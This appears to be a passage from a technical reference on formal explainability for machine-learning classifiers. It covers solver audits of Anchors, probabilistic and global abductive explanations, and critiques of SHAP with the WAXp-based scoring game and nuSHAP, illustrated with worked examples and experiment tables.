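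On the German credit data, 99.7% of the rules from Anchors matched at least one input with a different prediction. The last column gives the average size after the solver repaired the false explanations and removed unnecessary features from the true ones. To repair a rule, the program starts with all the instance's features and runs the deletion algorithm, trying to remove features outside the rule first to keep as much of the rule as possible.

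The comparison between the two tools is uneven. LIME must be told how many features to return, and the researchers gave it the size of an AXp they had already computed. As a result, its explanations were often longer and harder to refute than the other tool's.

Anchors guarantees a precision above the threshold, but the solver tested whether the precision was exactly 100%, so a counterexample does not show that the guarantee failed. A rule that is wrong for one input in a billion fails the solver's test, as does a rule that is wrong for half of them. On the German credit data, a typical rule fixed two of 21 features, so some combination of values for the other 19 would probably change the prediction.

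In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) defends the stricter test because the original paper defined an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter". He acknowledges that the audit treated every combination of feature values as possible, and that heuristic explanations did better on average when Yu and colleagues later evaluated them using background knowledge. But some counterexamples occur in real data. Ignatiev and colleagues discuss a small model of the zoo data for which Anchors explained that a pit viper is a reptile because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad in the same dataset matches this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

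Testing whether a rule holds with the promised probability requires measuring its precision, the share of matching inputs that receive the explained prediction. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues encoded binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, as logical formulas. They then counted the matching inputs, and those with the explained prediction, using an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. Across the income, lending and recidivism data, the quality of the rules varied widely, from fairly accurate on some datasets to rather inaccurate on others.

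This result is stronger evidence against Anchors than a single counterexample, but the two methods may measure precision over different distributions. The counter gives every allowed input equal weight, whereas Anchors estimates precision from perturbed inputs that resemble the data. A rule can therefore have a precision of 97% under one distribution and 60% under the other. Narodytska and colleagues also note that when any combination of values is allowed, ordinary sampling measures precision very efficiently. Counting is useful when complicated constraints make it hard to draw valid inputs at random.

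Proving a rule was also practical for the boosted trees. The solver took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average to check a rule, while Anchors took between 0.10 and 0.39 seconds to find it. The owner of a model this size therefore has little reason to rely on an estimate, but an outsider who can only query the model has to.

### Searching for the most precise short rule

Anchors builds its rules step by step and may miss better ones. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* describes a method that uses a constraint solver to search all rules with up to $k$ features for the one with the lowest error rate for a given instance. The method does not need access to the model's internals.

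The method does not minimise the error rate directly. It turns each candidate explanation into a small classifier that predicts the explained class for inputs that match and the other class for all the rest. The share of inputs on which this classifier disagrees with the model is its loss. A constraint solver then finds the rule with the lowest loss on a random sample. Learning theory shows that this loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the sample size satisfies

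$$n \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[k \ln m + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big].$$

With 60 features, rules of up to five features, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, that is about 19,300 inputs. This grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so doubling the number of features to 120 adds fewer than 3,000 inputs.

However, a rule with a low loss can still have low precision. The loss is a share of all inputs, while the error rate is a share of the inputs that match the rule, so the error rate can be as high as the loss divided by the rule's coverage. For example, a rule that fixes the values of five independent, evenly distributed binary features covers one input in 32, so if its loss is 1%, its error rate can be as high as 32%.

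Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for every instance, but claim that the error rate, averaged over random instances, is at most the loss. Their proof treats the rule as fixed while the instance varies, although the method computes a new rule for each instance. A classifier with three binary features that predicts 1 only for 111 shows that the claim can fail. Suppose rules can have at most one feature and all eight inputs are equally likely:

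| Instance | Best rule | Loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | predict 1 if $x_1 = 1$, otherwise 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| each of the other seven | always predict 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The average loss is 10/64 (about 16%), but the average error rate is 13/64 (about 20%). The guarantee on the loss still holds, but users need to test precision separately, for example on 300 fresh draws that match the rule.

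The experiments did measure precision separately. The researchers trained a neural network on each of 25 datasets, explained 100 random test instances per dataset, and estimated the error rates from 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random. They compared Anchors with two versions of their method. The full version minimises the loss, and the faster one counts only matching inputs with a different prediction. For rules of up to five features, the results were:

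| | Full version | Faster version | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate over the 25 datasets | 18% | 22% | 51% |
| Lowest for any dataset | 2% | 3% | 28% |
| Highest for any dataset | 66% | 69% | 97% |

The full version had a lower error rate than Anchors on every dataset. The faster version had a higher error rate than Anchors on one dataset, 35% against 30%. The full version often reached its limit of 60 seconds per explanation, while Anchors took less than a second. With only 1,000 inputs to learn from, the sample bound allows a loss about 22 percentage points above the best possible, so the good results are due more to the data than to the guarantee.

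The full version probably does better than the faster one because it also penalises rules for leaving out inputs that get the prediction being explained, which favours rules that match many rows. The faster version can choose a narrow rule that has no counterexample in the sample only because few rows match it.

The average error rate of 51% for Anchors is surprisingly high, given its precision setting of 99.5% in this experiment, and should be interpreted with caution. Koriche and colleagues attribute part of it to rules that predicted a different class from the model's prediction for the instance. The distribution of the test inputs may be another cause. The researchers divided each numerical feature into three bins, and the reported dimensions suggest that each bin became a binary feature. Since a value falls in only one bin, only three of the eight combinations of these binary features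 are possible. For the four measurements in the iris dataset, about 2% of uniformly drawn inputs would then describe possible flowers. If Anchors drew more realistic inputs, the test measured its precision mostly on inputs its rules were not meant to cover.

### Better use of queries

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, also assume only query access but prove bounds on both the size and the precision of the explanations. Their algorithm implicitly learns a decision tree that approximates the model. For a complex model, the full tree may be far too large to build, but explaining one instance requires only the path that the instance follows, and the features tested on that path form the explanation. As with Koriche and colleagues' method, the guarantee is for random instances, so an unusual applicant could still receive a poor explanation.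 Koriche and colleagues consider the algorithm too slow for practical use.

An explainer can also query the model on inputs that seem likely to be counterexamples. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) uses existing tools that look for a small change to an instance that alters the prediction. If such a tool may change only the features outside a proposed rule, any change it finds refutes the rule, and the changed features indicate what the rule is missing. This can expose a counterexample that random draws would almost never hit. But if a heuristic search finds nothing, the user learns little, because the 300-draw bound applies only to independent random draws. An explainer can use directed search to eliminate bad rules, then random draws to bound the error rate of the one that remains.

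### Computing precision from the model

An explainer with access to the model's internals can sometimes calculate precision exactly. A probabilistic abductive explanation, or relevant set, is a set of features whose precision, calculated from the model, is at least $\tau$. When $\tau = 100\%$ and every input has positive probability, this is the definition of a WAXp.

Decision trees make the calculation easy because every input follows exactly one path. In the tree for the running example, fixing $x_2 = 1$ leaves three paths. The path with $x_1 = 1$ has probability 1/2 and predicts 1. The path with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_4 = 1$ has probability 1/4 and predicts 1. The remaining path has probability 1/4 and predicts 0. The precision of $\{2\}$ is therefore exactly 75%, and calculating it involves no sampling and no risk $\delta$.

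For general models, the calculation is harder than testing a WAXp, because the explainer has to count counterexamples instead of finding one. For classifiers given as logical circuits, deciding whether a relevant set of a given size exists is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete. Problems in this class combine a search over candidates with a counting problem for each one. Koriche and colleagues consider the task beyond the reach of modern solvers.

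Another difficulty is that adding a feature can lower the precision. For 1111, the precision of $\{1\}$ is 62.5%, but that of $\{1,3\}$ is 50%, because among the inputs with $x_1 = 1$, three of the four with $x_3 = 0$ have prediction 1, compared with two of the four with $x_3 = 1$. A superset of a good explanation may therefore not be a good explanation, whereas every superset of a WAXp is a WAXp.

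This can make the deletion algorithm keep more features than necessary. Suppose a classifier has two features, each a digit from 0 to 9, and predicts 1 if both digits are 0 or neither is. For the instance with two zeros and a threshold of 80%, the algorithm starts with both features fixed and a precision of 100%. Freeing either one lowers the precision to 10%, so the algorithm keeps both. But freeing both at once gives a precision of 82%, so the empty set would have been enough. To be sure that no smaller set passes, an explainer may have to try all subsets. Finding a set that has no passing subset is NP-hard even for decision trees with a uniform distribution.

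*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* therefore uses locally minimal sets, which fall below the threshold if any single feature is removed. The deletion algorithm finds one in polynomial time for decision trees and in pseudo-polynomial time for naive Bayes classifiers, where the running time also depends on how large the numbers in the model are. In the experiments, most of the locally minimal sets had no smaller subset that met the threshold. Cases like the digit example are possible but apparently uncommon in trained decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers.

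### One explanation for all instances

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that the problem becomes easier if one set of features has to serve all instances. They define a value function that assigns a number to each set of features, and an explanation is a set whose value is at least $\tau$. The local value function is the precision for one instance. The global one is the average precision of the same set over instances drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. (The faithfulness framework also averages precision, but there each instance can have its own rule.)

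Fixing another feature never lowers the global value. The fixed features divide the inputs into groups that agree on those features. If $p_c$ is the probability that a random member of a group belongs to class $c$, two members drawn independently share a prediction with probability $\sum_c p_c^2$. The global value is the average of this sum over the groups, weighted by their probability. Fixing another feature splits the groups, and because squaring is a convex function, splitting cannot lower the average. In the running example, adding feature 3 to $\{1\}$ raises the global value from 57.8% to 59.4%, although it lowers the precision for 1111 from 62.5% to 50%.

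The deletion algorithm therefore works again, provided the explainer can compute the global value. It can do so in polynomial time if the distribution is empirical, meaning it comes from a finite dataset, and the model makes predictions in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimal global explanation then also takes polynomial time, while finding a minimal local one remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

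This hardness is consistent with the fast algorithms for samples, because those find an AXp with no exceptions in the sample, and adding a feature cannot make such an explanation invalid. The empirical distribution also appears to have a different meaning here. The paper proves that there is no useful approximation for the smallest local explanation even if the dataset has only one row. The problem would be trivial if the check only compared that row with the instance. It can be hard only if the explainer runs the model on inputs that combine the instance's values for the fixed features with the row's values for the free ones. A single row then gives up to $2^m$ such inputs, which a table of recorded predictions does not contain.

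Finding a smallest global explanation remains difficult, but a greedy algorithm that adds one feature at a time can find one of close to the smallest size. For contrastive explanations with independent features, the gain from adding a feature shrinks as the set grows, a property called submodularity. The greedy set is then at most $O(\ln n)$ times as large as the smallest set, for a dataset of $n$ rows. For sufficient sets, the gain grows instead, so the bound is weaker.

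The local contrastive value of a set of features is the probability that randomising them, with all others fixed, overturns the prediction. It supplements a CXp, which guarantees only that some change to its features overturns the prediction. For 1111, randomising feature 2 overturns the prediction half the time, since half the draws leave it at 1. Randomising features 1 and 4 overturns it a quarter of the time.

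The refused loan applicant gains little from the global results, because she wants to know why the bank refused her, and a set of features that works well on average may have low precision for her. An auditor who wants to know which features generally determine the bank's decisions can use a global explanation. With an empirical distribution, the auditor can compute one for any model.

### Rigour and the choice of distribution

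Researchers disagree about whether an explanation with exceptions can be rigorous. Marques-Silva argues that an explanation can mislead people if it also fits inputs with other predictions, and that nobody should use model-agnostic explainers where trust matters. Koriche and colleagues object that even the smallest exact explanation may have too many features for a person to understand. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The corrected explanations for the German credit data, with nine features on average, are at the upper end of this range. A probabilistic explanation can be shorter because it allows a known share of exceptions.

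The two sides are closer than this suggests. Marques-Silva also co-wrote *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, which accepts exceptions to make explanations shorter. The paper objects to probabilistic explanations built on model-agnostic methods, which it considers potentially unsound. Computing the precision from the model removes the risk $\delta$ of an unlucky sample, but this is a small advantage because about 2,000 draws already reduce that risk to one in a billion for an error rate of 1%. An exact calculation is more valuable when the tolerable error rate is tiny or valid inputs are hard to draw.

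Both kinds of guarantee depend on the distribution. For 1111, the set $\{1\}$ has a precision of 62.5% if all sixteen inputs are equally likely and 100% if only the seven rows of the sample can occur. Its precision can be close to zero if most matching inputs are 1001. Someone who chooses the distribution after seeing the explanation can therefore make almost any set look good or bad. A WAXp is a set with a precision of 100% under every distribution that allows matching inputs. For any other set, a distribution concentrated on the counterexamples can make the precision arbitrarily low.

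A probabilistic explanation can be as exact as a WAXp if it states the distribution, the error rate and the confidence. A bank can prove wrong, or support with evidence, the claim "Of recent applicants with your income and debts, the model would refuse at least 99%." Such a claim may become false when the economy changes and different people apply. It is also unreliable when people choose their inputs deliberately. If a fraud detector approves 99% of payments with certain features, a fraudster can copy those features and vary the rest, and the error rate for ordinary payments can't be used to predict how often the detector will catch him.

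## Feature importance computed from the explanation check

A refused applicant may also want to know how much each entry on the form mattered. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number that measures this. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Critics of SHAP want to base these numbers on the WAXp test instead. A program then has to run the test millions of times to explain a single prediction, so this approach is practical only if each test is fast.

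### Shapley values and the game behind SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced his values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A function $\nu$, called the characteristic function, gives the worth of every group of players. In feature attribution the players are features, and a group is a set of features fixed at the instance's values. Suppose a program fixes the features one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in worth at the moment the program fixes $i$:

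$$\mathrm{Sv}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula works for any $\nu$, and different choices give different scores.

SHAP defines the worth $\nu_e(S)$ as the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on $S$. Critics of SHAP object even to the exact Shapley values computed from $\nu_e$.

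Létoffé and colleagues show the problem with a model that has two binary features and outputs a number. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −0.5 for $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 for $x_2 = 1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, and no change to feature 2 alone can alter it. With all four inputs equally likely, the expected outputs are:

| Fixed features | none | $\{1\}$ | $\{2\}$ | $\{1,2\}$ |
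|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25. Fixing it second lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so feature 1 scores 0 even though it alone decides the prediction. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so it scores 0.25.

The exact zero requires both values of feature 2 to be equally likely, which a defender of SHAP could fairly call contrived. The wrong order occurs under a wider range of conditions. By this reference's calculation, if the two features are independent, feature 2 has the larger absolute score as long as $x_2 = 1$ in fewer than three quarters of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same fault.

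An expected output may not make sense for a classifier, because classes need not be numbers. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) compares two decision trees that differ only in the names of two classes, which are 4 and 7 in one tree and 2 and 3 in the other. In both trees, feature 1 alone decides the prediction for the chosen instance. Renaming classes should not affect which features mattered, but feature 1 scores 0 in the first tree and 0.278 in the second, where its score is the largest in absolute value.

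### How often the scores contradict relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) established that exact Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. To find out how often this happens, Marques-Silva reports a count over all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, with each of their sixteen inputs as an instance:

| Fault | Functions with at least one case |
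|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% |

These percentages count a function even if only one of its instances is affected. The last and worst fault occurs for 1,664 of the 1,048,576 instances, or 0.16%. The second fault has 105,184 cases, so it affects at most about a tenth of instances. The first is nearly universal but can be mild, since even a score barely different from 0 counts as a fault. Trained models are not random Boolean functions, so their rates could be higher or lower.

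Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP by He and Shaposhnik (2025), who acknowledge that studies have pointed out limitations but appeal to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and the more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. This answers the point about citations but does not fully answer the one about discoveries. If later experiments confirm that a feature SHAP ranked highly is important, SHAP was useful for deciding what to investigate. The refused applicant, however, has no later experiment to correct a wrong ranking. Other researchers suggest that domain experts should review SHAP's results, which Létoffé and colleagues consider error-prone for complex models.

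A better defence is that SHAP measures something else. In the two-feature example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the score of 0.25 correctly reflects this. The problem is how people describe the scores. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed the expected-value game in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0. This is true only if "influence" includes effects on inputs where $x_1 = 0$, which are irrelevant to someone asking about $(1, 1)$.

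### A game built on the WAXp test

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the characteristic function rather than Shapley's formula. Their replacement makes a set worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise:

$$\nu_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{WAXp}(S) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every superset of a WAXp is also a WAXp, so the worth of the fixed set never falls as a program fixes features one at a time. The worth starts at 0 and ends at 1, and exactly one feature in each ordering raises it. A feature's score is the share of orderings in which it completes a WAXp, and the scores add up to 1. Shapley and Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

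In the two-feature example, feature 1 completes the WAXp in both orderings, so it scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. A feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. If $i$ is irrelevant and $S \cup \{i\}$ is a WAXp, then $S \cup \{i\}$ contains an AXp without $i$, so $S$ was already a WAXp and adding $i$ does not raise its score. If $i$ belongs to an AXp $X$, then $X$ is a WAXp but $X \setminus \{i\}$ is not, so $i$ completes a WAXp in at least one ordering and scores above 0. Renaming the classes does not change the scores, because the WAXp test depends only on whether two predictions are the same.

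Marques-Silva's talk also describes a milder repair: setting the worth of a set of features to its precision. This removes the dependence on class names, and researchers have built it into a modified version of SHAP. The repair does not remove the faults for Boolean classifiers, because fixing an irrelevant feature can still change the precision.

The WAXp game avoids this by ignoring precision, so a set that keeps the prediction for all but one in a billion inputs gets the same value as the empty set. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, acknowledge that sets that are not WAXps can also carry important information. They propose two other scores that take such sets into account and measure how effectively each feature excludes adversarial examples.

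### Sampling the orderings

Computing the scores exactly can require testing all $2^m$ sets of features. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the scores with an algorithm that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009. The algorithm draws a random ordering of the features, fixes them in that order and gives one point to the feature that completes a WAXp. After many orderings, it divides each feature's points by the number of orderings.

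For the instance 1111 of the running example, suppose the ordering is 3, 1, 4, 2. Over the whole feature space, $\{3\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$ are not WAXps, because the input 1011 agrees with the instance on features 1, 3 and 4 but has prediction 0. Adding feature 2 makes the set a WAXp, so feature 2 gets the point.

The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\alpha$ of exceeding it. The experiments with nuSHAP used $\varepsilon = 0.0015$ and $\alpha = 0.015$. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.1 million orderings are enough to meet these limits. The worth rises only once in each ordering, so a binary search can find the feature that raises it without testing every step. With 60 features, this still takes about six tests per ordering, or about 6.5 million in total.

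A solver would be too slow for this. In the audit of Anchors described earlier, checking one explanation of a boosted-tree model took at least 0.05 seconds on average, so 6.5 million tests would take almost four days for a single prediction. nuSHAP can use the model-aware test where it is fast, as for decision trees. For complex models, it switches to the sample-based test, which runs in $O(mn)$ time regardless of the model.

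Listing the CXps of the sample first can make each test even faster, because the program can then compare each set with this list instead of with the rows. For the seven rows of the running example, the list contains only $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$.

### The running example with both tests

Four features have only 24 orderings, so both versions of the scores can be calculated by hand. The figures below were calculated for this reference and include SHAP's exact scores for comparison, with all sixteen inputs equally likely.

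| Feature | SHAP's game, feature space | WAXp game, feature space | WAXp game, seven rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Over the feature space, the AXps are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. Feature 2 completes a WAXp whenever feature 1 or feature 4 comes before it, which happens in two thirds of orderings. Feature 1 does so only if the three relevant features come in the order 2, 1, 4, and feature 4 only if they come in the order 2, 4, 1. Each of these orders has probability 1/6.

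On the seven rows, the AXps are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. Feature 1 completes a WAXp unless features 2 and 4 both come before it, so it scores 2/3. Feature 2 completes one only in the order 4, 2, 1, and feature 4 only in the order 2, 4, 1. The sample therefore swaps the scores of features 1 and 2, and a user would conclude that feature 1 mattered four times as much as feature 2, when the reverse is true. Adding the rows 1001 and 1011 to the sample would correct the list of AXps and therefore the scores.

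Sampling more orderings would not correct the swap, because it comes from inputs missing from the sample, and $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ limit only the error from sampling orderings. A user who sees an error of at most 0.0015 could easily mistake it for the distance from the model's true scores, but on these rows feature 1's score is off by 0.5.

If the sample is incomplete, the new game can still give importance to an irrelevant feature, which it was meant to prevent. On a sample of only 1111, 0000 and 1001, features 2 and 3 score 1/2 each, although feature 3 is irrelevant to the model's prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but this guarantee concerns relevance on the sample. They concede that sample-based explanations are "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

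Even correct scores contain less information than the explanations they are computed from. The table has two scores of 2/3, but feature 2 is necessary over the feature space without sufficing alone, while feature 1 suffices alone on the sample without being necessary there. This limitation is general because the two kinds of explanation are dual. If a feature completes a WAXp in some ordering, it completes a WCXp in the reverse ordering, so swapping the AXps with the CXps leaves every score unchanged. An applicant therefore still needs an AXp to find out whether her income alone guaranteed her refusal.

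### The comparison with SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, using five types of model. They explained 50 random instances per tabular dataset and 20 MNIST images, using SHAP's sampled inputs for both tools.

To compare the two rankings, they used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top. With their settings, it is

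$$\sum_{d=1}^{5} 0.5^d A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the share of features that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. SHAP's scores can be negative, so they ranked its features once by score and once by absolute value. The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation of the overlap to expect if one of the rankings were random.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap, by score | Mean overlap, by absolute value | Random ranking |
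|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
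| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The tools disagree substantially on most of the datasets, but their rankings are related on nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. This is a fair description of MNIST, where the highest overlap for any image was 0.06, but not of iris or mux6, where the mean overlaps are 0.84 and 0.70. Even on spambase, the overlap is more than ten times what a random ranking would give.

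The overlap cannot reach 1 because the sum is cut off at five features. Two identical rankings score only about 0.97, or 0.94 on iris, which has four features. The paper also describes the absence of any overlap of 1 as surprising, but the highest overlaps reported for corral, mux6 and iris are exactly these values, so the two tools seem to have agreed completely for some instances.

Two rankings can also have a low overlap when they differ only slightly. Exact SHAP scores rank the features of the running example 2, 1, 4, 3, and the WAXp game on the seven rows gives 1, 2, 4, 3 if feature 2 comes first in the tie with feature 4. These rankings differ only in the order of the first two features, but their overlap is 0.44. SHAP ranks the right feature first, and the sample-based scores do not. Disagreement between the tools therefore does not show which is right about the model.

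How much the disagreement shows depends on how much of the feature space was sampled. On corral and mux6, nuSHAP used an average of almost all 64 possible inputs, so its scores there should be almost the same as the model-aware ones. SHAP also ran in its exact mode on these datasets. The remaining disagreement is therefore probably due mostly to the difference between the two games, and it supports the claim that SHAP's rankings often differ from those based on WAXps. On MNIST, nuSHAP used an average of 2,930 inputs, a negligible part of the feature space for 784 pixels, so the lack of overlap might be due to SHAP, the sample or both.

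The average times per explanation confirm that the sample-based test is fast enough for this purpose. nuSHAP was faster than SHAP on six of the eleven datasets. It took 48.9 seconds on MNIST, where SHAP took 281.3, but 1.5 seconds on corral, where SHAP took 0.1. However, nuSHAP reused inputs that SHAP had already drawn, so its times probably exclude the time spent querying the model.

A more informative experiment would compare both tools with scores from the model-aware WAXp test. This is practical for four of the datasets already used, because their models are logistic regressions and decision trees, for which the test takes polynomial time over the whole feature space. The experiment would measure separately how often SHAP's game causes misrankings and how often an incomplete sample does.
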